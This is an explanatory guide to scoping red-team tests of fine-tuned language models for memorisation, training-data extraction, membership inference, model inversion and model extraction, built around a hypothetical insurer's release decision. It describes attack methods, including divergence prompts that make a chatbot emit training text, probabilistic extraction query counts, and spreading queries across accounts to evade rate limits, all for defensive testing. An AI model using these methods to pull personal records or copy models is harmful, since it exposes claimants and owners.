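# Red teaming for memorisation, inversion and model extraction: scope, independence and release decisions

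## What model-layer threats are and who decides on a release

Red teaming a machine learning model means attacking it in a planned exercise to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. Model-layer threats are attacks that get information out of the trained model itself: its training data, facts about the people in that data, or its own parameters and abilities. Most public discussion of red teaming concerns a different problem, chatbots that produce harmful text when a user words the request cleverly. Before releasing a model, an organisation needs to know how exposed the model is to model-layer threats, and somebody has to decide whether that exposure is tolerable.

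A hypothetical insurer downloads an openly available language model and trains it further on 60,000 of its own claims files to draft replies to claimants. The files contain names, diagnoses, bank details and settlement sums. The insurer now wants to offer the model to the independent brokers who sell its policies.

### How records end up in a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. Fine-tuning, which the insurer did, continues this process on a smaller, more specialised set of texts.

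This procedure does not distinguish general knowledge from specific details. "We regret to inform you" and a claimant's account number are both text to predict, and the only way to predict an account number reliably is to store it. A model has memorised specific training data when its weights encode that data, whether or not anyone ever extracts it. For example, the insurer's model has memorised a claimant's settlement letter if its weights encode the letter's wording.

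Models vary widely in how much they memorise. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, place trained models on a range from a summary statistic to a copy of the original records. A linear regression with a handful of coefficients sits near the harmless end, while a model with billions of weights has room for a great deal of detail about individuals. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, find that language models memorise more when they are larger, train for longer and, above all, see repeated data. In one experiment they cite, models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens (words or pieces of words) as models trained with duplicates removed. In a comparison of fine-tuning methods they report, adjusting only the model's final layer carried the highest risk, and training small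 add-on modules carried less.

Theoretical work has shown that for some tasks a model must memorise parts of its training data to reach near-optimal accuracy, so memorisation is not always a bug that careful engineers can avoid.

### Two forms of release

The insurer can give the brokers the model file, or keep the file and use it to answer their queries. This choice largely determines what an attacker can do.

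Releasing a model's weights means handing over the file. Recipients can copy it, inspect it and query it without limit, and the insurer cannot recall it. If someone publishes a better attack two years later, every copy is vulnerable to it. A query service gives access only to the model's answers. The provider decides who may ask, how often and how much each answer contains, and it can tighten those rules or shut the service down. Brännvall and colleagues point out that this control has gaps, since an attacker can spread queries over many accounts to get round a limit, and withdrawing the service does not take back answers already given.

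Query services also differ in what they return. Some give only a label or a piece of text, while others add probabilities or an explanation of the result. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit such explanations, describes an experiment on copying a small network that reads handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries when the service also revealed how sensitive its output was to each pixel, but needed 1,000 queries with labels alone. Limiting attackers to query access is therefore weak reassurance until someone has documented what a query returns.

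Who receives the model also matters legally. Under the European Data Protection Board's consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data may be anonymous for one party and personal for another.

### The threats and their names

Data extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorised training data. For example, a broker might type the opening line of a real settlement letter, and the model might complete it with the claimant's name and the settlement amount.

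Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. For example, someone who has a copy of a neighbour's accident report might see that the model assigns its exact wording an unusually high probability, and conclude that the neighbour made a claim. Learning that a person's record was in the training data can itself be a disclosure, for instance where everyone in the data has the same rare disease. Attackers also use membership inference in data extraction, to separate real training text from text the model has made up.

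Model inversion means using a model to reconstruct features of its training records or a person's hidden attributes. For example, an attacker who knows a claimant's age, town and settlement sum could use the model to infer the diagnosis. Inversion is the hardest of the threats to define, because a good guess need not be a leak. If most settlements of that size follow back injuries, the model may have learned only that general pattern. The guess indicates a leak if it would be worse from a model trained without that claimant's file.

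Model extraction is copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. For example, a competitor might send the insurer's service a hundred thousand made-up claims, keep the replies and train its own model on them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, an ordinary engineering technique that becomes a form of model extraction when the owner of the queried model has not given permission.

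*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, gives each of these attacks a name and an identifier. Its names are the most widely usable set, and they fit the definitions above closely but not perfectly.

| Term | NIST name and identifier | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | None | NIST discusses it as a cause of attacks, not as an attack |
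| Data extraction | Data extraction, NISTAML.038 | The NIST section with this identifier also covers stolen prompts and stolen models |
| Membership inference | Membership inference, NISTAML.033 | No difference |
| Model inversion | Data reconstruction, NISTAML.032 | NIST uses "model inversion" for one technique within this class, and "attribute inference" for guessing a person's hidden attribute |
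| Model extraction | Model extraction, NISTAML.031 | The NIST glossary mentions only architecture and parameters; the main text also covers copies that merely perform alike |

Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index of identifiers begins, so it is safer to copy identifiers from the body of the document. The taxonomy also has an entry for property inference (NISTAML.034), in which an attacker tries to learn facts about the training data as a whole, such as the share of claims the insurer disputed.

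The table shows why a test plan should never use "extraction" on its own. Data extraction harms the people in the records, while model extraction harms the model's owner. A test for one provides almost no evidence about the other, so readers of a report that lists "extraction: no findings" can't tell which was tested. The two are still connected, because an attacker with a good copy of a model can study it at leisure and use it to prepare attacks on the training data.

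### Where prompt abuse comes in

Prompt abuse covers inputs that make a model produce harmful or forbidden output or act against its instructions. It differs from a model-layer threat in what the attacker gains. An attacker who tricks the insurer's model into writing a convincing medical certificate gets a fake document, while one who carries out data extraction gets a real claimant's file. Vassilev and colleagues make much the same distinction, treating "misuse" and "privacy compromise" as separate attacker goals.

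The techniques overlap, though, because a hostile prompt can also extract training data. The best-known case is a "divergence attack" that Xiong and colleagues describe. The prompt pushes a chatbot out of its trained conversational manner, and it falls back on continuing text as it did before that training. The chatbot then produced up to 150 times as much verbatim training text as it did under ordinary use. A team that is already trying to break a model's instructions can therefore test for both problems in one exercise, provided that it checks the output for broken rules and for matches with real training records. A team that checks only for broken rules will miss a leaked letter, because it looks like any other letter.

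Leaks from a chatbot's database can be confused with leaks from the model itself. Many chatbots fetch documents from a database and place them in the prompt before the model answers. If a broker gets such a chatbot to reveal another client's file, the file came from the database, not the model's weights. Better access rules on the database will fix that leak, but they won't stop a model from revealing a file it has memorised.

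### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a training method with a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the model. Suppose two training runs are identical except that one omits a single claimant. For every set S of models that training might produce, the method guarantees that P(S with the claimant) ≤ e^ε × P(S without the claimant) + δ, and the same holds with the two runs swapped. The number ε sets how far the runs may differ, and δ is a very small extra allowance. With ε = 0.1 and δ near zero, no outcome can be more than about 11% more likely because the claimant took part; with ε = 1 the factor is 2.7. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, caps the influence of each training example at every step and then adds random noise. An attacker who cannot tell the two runs apart cannot infer membership, whatever else the attacker knows, and the bound limits reconstruction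 of the claimant's data for the same reason. It gives no protection against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. The noise also reduces accuracy, so organisations often accept a large ε. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which is a very loose worst-case guarantee, since e^19.61 is over 300 million. The actual leakage may be far smaller, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing with real attacks alongside the proof. The protection also depends on what counted as "one person's data" in training, since a guarantee that covers one file is weaker for a claimant with twelve.

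### What counts as red teaming

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Its meaning for AI is still loose. The NIST glossary defines it broadly as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), limits the term to evaluation by a third party. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, objects to using the term for prompt hacking alone. That usage leaves out models that take no text, and it emphasises harmful output over defence against attackers. The objection also applies to model-layer threats, which a prompt-hacking contest can miss entirely.

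The NIST definition is the most useful of these because it does not specify who does the testing. Red teaming still needs to be distinguished from benchmark evaluations, penetration tests and audits. A benchmark evaluation asks every model the same questions and produces a comparable score, whereas a red team changes its approach according to what it finds. The distinction is not absolute, because some tests for memorisation use a fixed list of prompts. A penetration test tries to break into the systems around the model, such as logins, servers and storage. If a penetration tester downloads the insurer's weights from an unprotected storage folder, that is file theft, not model extraction, and a different team has to fix it. An audit checks records and practice against stated criteria without attacking anything. For example, an auditor might check whether the insurer ran a red-team exercise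 and acted on the results.

### From test to sign-off

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not cover how an organisation should decide about a model once it knows of the attacks, and they do not recommend how much risk to accept. Each organisation has to settle both for itself. A workable decision chain has five parts.

1. Someone sets the scope: which threats, against which form of release, with how much effort.
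2. Testers carry out the attacks.
3. They record each finding, including the attacks that failed.
4. A risk owner decides what to do about it. This is the named person who answers for the risk and may accept what remains of it.
5. Someone with the authority to do so gives the release sign-off, the formal approval without which the model does not leave the organisation or reach users.

At the insurer, the head of claims might be the risk owner and the chief risk officer might sign off. The risk owner can ask for a fix, insist on a query service instead of releasing the weights, or go ahead. Going ahead with a known remaining risk is risk acceptance, and it needs a written record that names who accepted the risk. Majumdar and colleagues note that organisations need not address every risk a red team finds, but the exercise is only for show unless they track the findings, rank them and check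 that fixes work.

Testing is deliberately kept separate from the release decision. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a test should be sufficiently independent of that decision, as it is when banks validate their financial models. They also stress that a failed attack may mean only that the attack was weak. A test that finds nothing is therefore evidence for the risk owner to weigh, and testers who treat it as permission to release are making the risk owner's decision.

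An organisation's control over the chain depends on where its model came from. An organisation that trains a model from scratch controls the whole chain. It has the training data, so its testers can compare suspicious output with the originals, and it can remove duplicates or retrain with differential privacy if the results are bad. The model is also the organisation's own product, so model extraction is a direct commercial threat.

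The insurer is in a more awkward position because it fine-tuned someone else's model. It can test thoroughly for its own 60,000 files, but probably not for whatever data the original developer used, which it will also be passing on. Fine-tuning can even increase the risk to that data. Xiong and colleagues cite an attack that uses it to recover personal data from a model's original training. However, anyone can download the base model, so a competitor who copies the insurer's version gains only what the fine-tuning added. In a project to select security controls for different uses of AI, NIST plans separate guidance for AI developers and for users of AI systems. An outline from that project groups fine-tuning a predictive model with using one. That grouping is risky for model-layer threats, because an organisation that fine-tunes a model has put records into its weights and is in this respect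 a developer.

An organisation that only buys access to a model has no weights to release and usually no training data to compare outputs with. Its testers can send prompts, but they will struggle to tell a memorised letter from an invented one unless they recognise one of their own documents. The scope is therefore limited to what the organisation itself puts at risk, mainly the text it sends to the provider. Whether the provider may train on that text is a matter for the contract as much as for a test. The risk owner has to rely largely on the provider's evidence when approving the model for use by staff or customers. A buyer that trains its own model on the provider's answers without permission is itself carrying out model extraction.

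## Setting the scope of the exercise

The insurer has 60,000 claims files containing 200,000 letters, and it hopes to supply the model to brokers at 40 partner firms. It could offer the firms a query service that returns only text, or send them the weights to run on their own machines. Before fine-tuning, the insurer set aside another 3,000 files, with about 10,000 letters, as matched controls. These are records similar to the tested ones but kept out of training, and they show how well an attack can do without memorisation.

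A scope is a short written plan that fixes which attacks the testers will run, what they assume about the attacker and which results count as a failure. The best time to write it is before training. Brännvall and colleagues warn that an organisation that waits until the model is ready may discover a leak when its only remaining options are to retrain the model or restrict the release. The insurer had matched controls because it kept some files out of training. Otherwise, it would have had to use newer letters for comparison, which differ in dates and wording from the ones used in training.

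### The data and the form of release

The scope starts with a list of the data in the model and the people it concerns. The insurer's list covers more than claimants, because the letters quote doctors' reports, name witnesses and other drivers, and sometimes repeat correspondence that a partner firm wrote. The list should count people as well as letters. Each file holds more than three letters on average, so one person's details may appear many times, which makes them easier to memorise. The insurer also held back whole files for this reason, since a held-back letter is a poor control if another letter in the same file, with the same diagnosis, went into training. The base model's original training data needs an entry too, even if it is only "unknown" and a link to the developer's documentation.

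The next step is to state the form of release precisely enough to test it. For a query service, this means specifying who may log in, how many queries they may send, what each answer contains and which filters it passes through.

Once the insurer ships the weights to 40 firms under contract, it can't recall them any more than it could after open publication, even though the arrangement may look like a compromise between publication and a query service. Brännvall and colleagues add that a partner may later obtain further information about the same people, for example through a data breach. More copies also raise the risk of theft. If each firm independently had a 1% chance of having the file stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 33%.

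### Choosing the threats

The choice of threats follows largely from the kind of model and the form of release.

| Kind of model | Tests for a query service | Tests for a weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Small statistical model, such as a regression with a few coefficients | Review of documents and risk indicators; membership inference if these raise doubts | The same |
| Model that contains its training records, such as a nearest-neighbour model | Data extraction and membership inference | None, because the file should not leave |
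| Classifier or scoring model built on personal records | Membership inference, model inversion and model extraction, using only what the service returns | Membership inference and model inversion, including reconstruction from the weights |
| Language model trained or fine-tuned on personal records | Data extraction, membership inference, model inversion and model extraction through the service; prompt abuse | Data extraction, membership inference and model inversion with unlimited queries and no filters; prompt abuse |
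| Another company's model, used through its service | Data extraction aimed at the organisation's own documents | Not applicable |

Model extraction is not in the right-hand column because the recipients already have the model. The contract determines what they may do with it.

The two columns partly overlap. The best-established membership inference attacks use only a model's outputs, and under idealised assumptions about training, an attacker who can already measure how well the model fits a record gains nothing from seeing the weights. Other attacks do benefit from the weights. Brännvall and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a significant part of the training data from a classifier's parameters, so a membership inference test that finds no leakage doesn't rule out every risk of releasing the weights.

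Suppose the insurer had commissioned a test for prompt abuse only. The testers would have sent 5,000 hostile prompts, looked for insults, forged certificates and leaked instructions, and reported the few that worked. They would have learned nothing about membership inference or model extraction, which need only harmless-looking requests, or about reconstruction from the weights, which needs no prompts. They would also have missed a real claimant's letter among the 5,000 outputs. The usual remedy for prompt abuse, a filter on the query service, does not protect copies of the weights held outside the insurer.

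### The attacker's access, knowledge and query budget

For the query service, testers should receive output in the same format as the brokers. Restricting the output slows an attack but doesn't rule it out. For the weight release, testers should have unrestricted access to the weight file.

What the attacker knows can matter as much as access. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment on a fine-tuned language model in which the attackers trained a second model for comparison. When they trained it on data from the same source as the target's, the attack identified 18.9% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records from outside the training data (a false positive rate of 1%). With similar data from a different source, it identified 4.9%. The partner firms have years of letters from the insurer in their own archives, so the insurer should assume the better-informed attacker.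 The attacker also doesn't need any particular skill, because under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, a technique counts if the partner could hire someone to apply it.

The query budget should cover more than one account. If each firm may send 500 queries a day, a single firm can collect 182,500 answers in a year, and someone with stolen logins from all 40 firms can collect 7.3 million. One AI provider has described model extraction campaigns at this scale, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. The insurer's partners can't open accounts at will, so the single-firm figure is more realistic for its service than for a public one. But a test limited to one firm's allowance would miss attacks that combine several firms' allowances through cooperation or stolen passwords.

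How strong an attacker to assume is a judgement call. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, which is a good reason to include simple ones. Brännvall and colleagues suggest assuming a stronger attacker than expected when a release can't be withdrawn. If such a test finds nothing, the result also covers attackers who know less, provided the attack tested is close to the best possible one. If it finds a leak, the danger from a typical broker may be smaller than the result suggests. Strong assumptions seem right for the weights, because the insurer can't withdraw them once released. These assumptions provide a margin against attackers with more information or computing power, but not against better methods invented later.

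### Metrics and pass levels

Before any test runs, the insurer should write down the attacks, the measures and the results that would count as a pass. If testers choose among attacks or thresholds after seeing the results, a favourable outcome is more likely to occur by chance. Choosing the pass level afterwards is worse still, because by then the release has a date and people are waiting for it.

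Each threat needs its own measure. For data extraction, the insurer might count how often the model correctly completes a claimant's personal details in training letters and in matched controls. Model inversion needs a similar comparison of how often diagnoses are guessed correctly. For model extraction, the insurer could measure how closely a copy built within the query budget matches the original on new claims.

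For membership inference, the insurer sets a pass level of 1%, meaning that the attack must identify fewer than 1% of the training letters at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. With 200,000 training letters, the model could pass even if the attack identified almost 2,000 of them, about 200 of which would be expected by chance. Measurement cannot settle whether this is tolerable, so the risk owner has to decide.

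The pass level must also be one the test can check. In a worked example by Brännvall and colleagues with this false positive rate and 1,000 training records, the test reliably detects a problem only when it flags about 0.8% of the records or more. A test of this size can just check a pass level of 1%, but a level of 0.3% would need a sample of roughly 10,000 records.

Some failures should be unacceptable however rarely they occur. Majumdar and colleagues advise organisations to specify what a system must never do as well as what it should do. The insurer could decide, for instance, not to release the weights if a single bank account number is recovered from them, even if the average results are good.

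### Handling the test data and stopping

Testers need to check what they find against real claim letters, so the test itself uses personal data. Brännvall and colleagues recommend running it in the training environment, under the same controls, and before anyone deletes the training data. After deletion, a reviewer can read the old test report but can't repeat the comparison.

Each successful data extraction also copies a claimant's details into the testers' logs, where they may have less protection than in the claims system. The insurer should therefore name the people who may see raw outputs, say where the logs are kept, and set a date for deleting them. Outside testers may be able to work with scores and redacted text for most attacks.

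Finally, the scope needs a stopping rule. The usual rule is that testers run every planned attack to the end of its query budget. Without it, a team under time pressure can stop after a week without findings and report that it found nothing. Stopping early makes sense when a result has already failed the release, such as the bank account number. Even then, it may be worth continuing for a while, because whoever fixes the model will want to know whether the leak affects one file or a thousand.

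### What rules and guides ask for

Apart from the European data protection standard for anonymous models, the closest thing to a legal duty to address these threats is Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to have security measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "confidentiality attacks". The article does not define the term or prescribe a test. Any ordinary reading of the term would cover data extraction, membership inference and model inversion, and probably model extraction.

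The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. High-risk systems on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A model that drafts letters is probably not high-risk, but one that sets health insurance prices probably is.

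The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is more practical, though OWASP still classes it as an incubator project. The guide has 32 tests in four groups (application, model, infrastructure and data), and tests for model-layer threats appear in all four. OWASP places model extraction with the application tests (APP-09), membership inference and inversion with the model tests (MOD-04 and MOD-05), exposure of training data with the data tests (DAT-01), and theft of a model during development with the infrastructure tests (INF-06). An organisation that orders "the OWASP application tests" will get tests for prompt injection and model extraction but none for membership inference, so listing the tests by number is safer.

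In the United States, NIST is preparing overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay is a selection of controls adapted to a particular use. NIST's annotated outline *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (January 2026) proposes several controls relevant to scope.

| Control | What the outline contains |
|---|---|
| CA-08 and SA-11(05), penetration testing | Names only |
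| SA-11(02), developer threat modelling and vulnerability analysis | Developers keep their picture of the threats up to date from development to deployment |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No deployment unless the model meets metrics that the organisation has defined |
| SC-07(10), prevention of exfiltration | Tests for leaks, with a frequency that depends on how sensitive the data is |
| SI-19(06), differential privacy | Name only |

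SC-07(10) is the most relevant of these because NIST links it to membership inference, data reconstruction, property inference and model extraction. The metrics control supports setting pass levels in advance. Neither control is in the "moderate" set that the outline uses as its starting point, so an organisation that meets that set can't assume it has covered them.

The outline covers only predictive models, such as those that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. Guidance on generative models like the insurer's is due in a separate volume. NIST had planned to publish the first full drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline. The page's title follows a 29 September executive order directing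 federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's acronym changed from COSAiS to COSIS, but older documents keep the old name, so anyone looking for a new draft should search for both.

### Broad scopes and shallow tests

A scope that covers four model-layer threats, two forms of release and prompt abuse could lead to shallow testing, because the budget is fixed and each extra threat takes time from the others. Shallow testing is a serious problem because a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. In a study of image classifiers that Brännvall and colleagues report, a membership inference attack identified 12.9% of training records when testers compared the target with 64 reference models trained on similar data. With 8 reference models, one version of the attack identified 9.2% and another only 2.7%. The insurer would have to repeat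 its fine-tuning 64 times to produce 64 reference models.

Staged testing is better than narrowing the scope, which would free up money for deeper tests but leave the assessor with no evidence about some threats. The assessor first screens the model cheaply, using documents and simple indicators, and keeps the expensive attacks for models and threats that need them.

Findata, the Finnish authority that governs the reuse of health and social data, requires researchers to complete a 28-question form before they take a model out of its secure environment. The questions cover the model, its training data, performance, intended use and any privacy techniques, and one is about testing against attacks. Findata then makes a risk-based judgement. SACRO-ML, a set of software tools for similar secure environments, checks the type of model and its settings before training and warns about choices that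 tend to leak data. After training, it runs membership inference attacks and tries to infer people's hidden attributes.

The gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data is a useful screening indicator. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of its training records and 85% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "in the training data" whenever the classifier is right will flag 95% of the training records and 85% of the others, an advantage of ten percentage points from the gap alone. A large gap therefore proves that there is some leakage, but a small gap proves much less because it is an average, and a few people may still be badly exposed.

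Settings have the same weakness. GRAIMATTER, a set of recommendations for secure research environments, reports that many settings that looked safe with one dataset proved highly unsafe with another. Screening is therefore better at catching dangerous models than at clearing safe ones. Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether documents and indicators can ever be enough without an attack. Their most favourable case for relying on them is a hospital's regression model with a few coefficients, several thousand patients and almost equal accuracy on training and new data. Skipping the attack seems reasonable in that case, provided that someone records why.

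The insurer's model needs more testing. GRAIMATTER suggests checking that a model file is orders of magnitude smaller than its training data. At 2 kilobytes each, 200,000 letters come to 400 megabytes, while a language model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, 40 times as much. The check is crude, because most of those weights encode what the base model learned earlier, but the result gives no grounds for skipping the attacks.

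The insurer can still save work by testing in stages, starting with data extraction and membership inference on the weights. If strong attacks fail, they are unlikely to succeed through a text-only service, and the team can spend the remaining time on model extraction. If any succeed, the insurer knows not to ship the file, and the team repeats only the successful attacks under the service's restrictions.

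### The system around the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue instead that AI red teaming is already too narrow. In their view, most exercises look for flaws in a model and neglect the software, people and organisation around it, including insiders. They also object to testing only what a company has already built. They propose red teaming the whole system through seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Findings about the model would inform the testing of the system, and vice versa.

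The criticism applies to the insurer. The same claim letters sit in its document database, its backups and the logs of what brokers type into the service, and a thief might find it easier to use any of these than to run a membership inference attack. Backups may also last longer than the model. But the paper offers an argument rather than a comparison of exercises, and it mainly criticises the testing of chatbots for bad behaviour. The insurer still needs the model tests, because reviewing the surrounding system will not show how much the weights have memorised.

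The insurer can list the parts of the system that the exercise leaves out and name who covers each of them. OWASP's *AI security testing* conveniently divides the work into conventional penetration testing, checks that the model still performs as intended, and attacks on the model itself. The insurer's existing penetration testers can test the logins, the database and the backups. If the insurer ships the weights, though, 40 other companies will hold much of the system, and the insurer can test their storage and access controls only if the contracts allow it.

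## Testing how much training data a model gives back

The insurer's testers first try to extract training data from the weights. They have 200,000 letters that were used in training and about 10,000 matched controls that were not. The standard method is to give the model the start of a training letter and see whether it writes the rest.

### The prefix test

Testers take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and give the model the first 50 (about 37 English words), called the prefix. If the next 50 tokens the model writes match the original continuation, called the suffix, it has reproduced the passage. The research literature calls this test "discoverable extraction". The memorisation rates in developers' reports are usually the share of passages that the model reproduced in this test.

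Where to split a letter depends on what the testers want to know. Random splits estimate how much of the letters' text the model reproduces overall. A split just before the diagnosis or the settlement sum tests for the leak the insurer fears most. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) notes that most earlier work gave the model the prefix without the text around it. But a partner firm with the whole claim file in its archive could supply much more than 50 tokens, so the insurer should also try longer prefixes.

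A match can be exact or approximate. Google's tests count a 50-token passage as approximately memorised if inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens turns the output into the original (an edit distance of 10%). Exact matching alone misses a lot of memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia text. They could recover 1.42% of passages word for word and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. For some passages, the model had no chance of producing the exact text but an over 85% chance of producing something very close.

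When a model reproduces personal data with errors, where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. A medical letter that ends "Yours faithfully" instead of "Yours sincerely" still exposes the patient's diagnosis, whereas a single wrong digit protects an account number. Somebody therefore has to read the approximate matches to judge what they disclose.

### How many queries an attacker needs

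Most query services can answer the same prompt in different ways because they pick each token at random, favouring the likely ones. The standard prefix test instead uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Each prefix then has only one possible answer, which can be a misleading measure of how much training data the model gives back.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. For each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the most likely token was the correct one. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the original text. The standard test would record a failed extraction, even though the model had a 16.2% chance of writing out the whole passage with random sampling.

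Hayes and colleagues therefore propose measuring how many attempts a passage would take. Let p_z be the chance that one query returns the suffix of passage z. One query fails with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n. An attacker who wants at least one success with probability p therefore needs 1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, which rearranges to:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

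If p_z is 0.1% and the attacker wants a 95% chance of success, n is log(0.05) / log(0.999), or about 3,000 queries. For the Pythia passage, 17 queries would be enough.

Testers who have the weights can calculate p_z by feeding the model the whole passage once, instead of sending thousands of queries. They read off the probability of each correct token and multiply the 50 probabilities together. If every correct token has an 87% chance, the model has only about a 0.1% chance of producing all 50. Hayes and colleagues checked this method by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to a newer kind of language model that does not have to write from left to right.

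The formula connects the test to the query budget in the scope. A partner firm with 500 queries a day could send 3,000 in six days. In a year, it could send enough to have a 95% chance of extracting each of about 60 passages with a p_z of 0.1%, or a single passage with a p_z as low as 1 in 61,000.

An attacker also has to know which outputs reproduce the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that one exact reproduction may come with hundreds of inexact ones. Hayes and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that attackers can check many secrets, such as card numbers, by other means. A diagnosis is harder to check than a bank account number, so the 3,000 queries may yield a list of plausible diagnoses with nothing to show which is true.

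Hayes and colleagues chose not to recommend a safe value of n, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may be intolerable for personal data. They suggest comparing n with the number of queries an attacker could make, which a query service's provider can cap with a rate limit.

Approximate matches take more computation to measure because there are so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token texts differ from a given suffix in at most two places. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues estimate that a reliable figure for a passage with a 0.1% chance of being reproduced takes about 100,000 sampled outputs. They instead search only the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close to the original. This takes about as much computation as 20 samples and gives a minimum, since the search can miss some close matches. Testing 10,000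 letters this way would take about as much computation as 200,000 sampled outputs, instead of a billion.

### Why a raw rate misleads

Suppose the insurer's model completes a letter with "we regret to inform you that your policy does not cover this type of damage". It may have memorised that letter or learned the usual wording of the insurer's rejection letters. Testing it only on training letters can't show which.

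*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a deliberately silly test. The researchers told a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages in the prompt. It repeated training passages almost perfectly, and did equally well with passages from outside the training data. They also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that will make a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take. It worked just as well on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but the method's success is not evidence that it did.

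Estimates of how much training data a model gives back can depend heavily on the measure, as a current dispute shows. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three commercial or open models on some books, then prompted them with plot summaries of others, 81 in all, taking 100 outputs for each excerpt. It reported that, in the best cases, the outputs covered 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words, whereas the usual minimum is about 37, and it pools outputs totalling roughly 100 times the length of the book. The summaries also contained phrases from the books. The study removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but Cooper thinks leaks from the summaries remained a risk.

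Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, are real memorisation, but disputes the headline figure. Nobody can tell how much of that figure is coincidence without running the same procedure on books the models had never seen. Cooper helped to develop the stricter methods and so is not neutral, but the objection about missing controls seems right to me given the study's design.

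The length of a matching passage is only a rough measure of how hard it is to guess. An eight-digit account number takes up far fewer than 50 tokens, but a blind guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right, so even one correct completion is strong evidence of memorisation. Completing an accident claim with "back injury" is much weaker evidence, because the phrase is a likely guess in any such claim. The insurer should therefore test short personal details separately from 50-token passages, since an output could reveal an account number without matching 50 tokens of any letter.

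### The matched comparison, step by step

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a formal procedure called a conformal test. The insurer would run it as follows.

1. Choose the training passages and the matched controls by the same rule, so that they have the same source, format and length.
2. Before looking at any results, fix the model, the prompts, the score and the acceptable false positive rate, α. Here the score is p_z and α is 0.1%.
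3. Score all N controls and rank them from highest to lowest. Calculate α(N + 1), round it down to a whole number K, and use the K-th highest control score as the threshold. With 10,000 controls, α(N + 1) is 10.001, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.
4. Score each training passage in the same way, and count it as memorised only if its score is above the threshold. A tie doesn't count.

If a passage was not in the training data and the controls are well matched, its score comes from the same distribution as theirs. It is then equally likely to take any of the 10,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of meeting the threshold by landing in the top ten is 10 in 10,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds whatever the distribution is. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be, since 10,000 controls can't support a false positive rate below 1 in 10,001.

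Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried the comparison on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024, after the cutoff. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training suffixes and 1.84% of the control suffixes, or about 24% as many. Without the controls, they would have counted all of the 7.54% as memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

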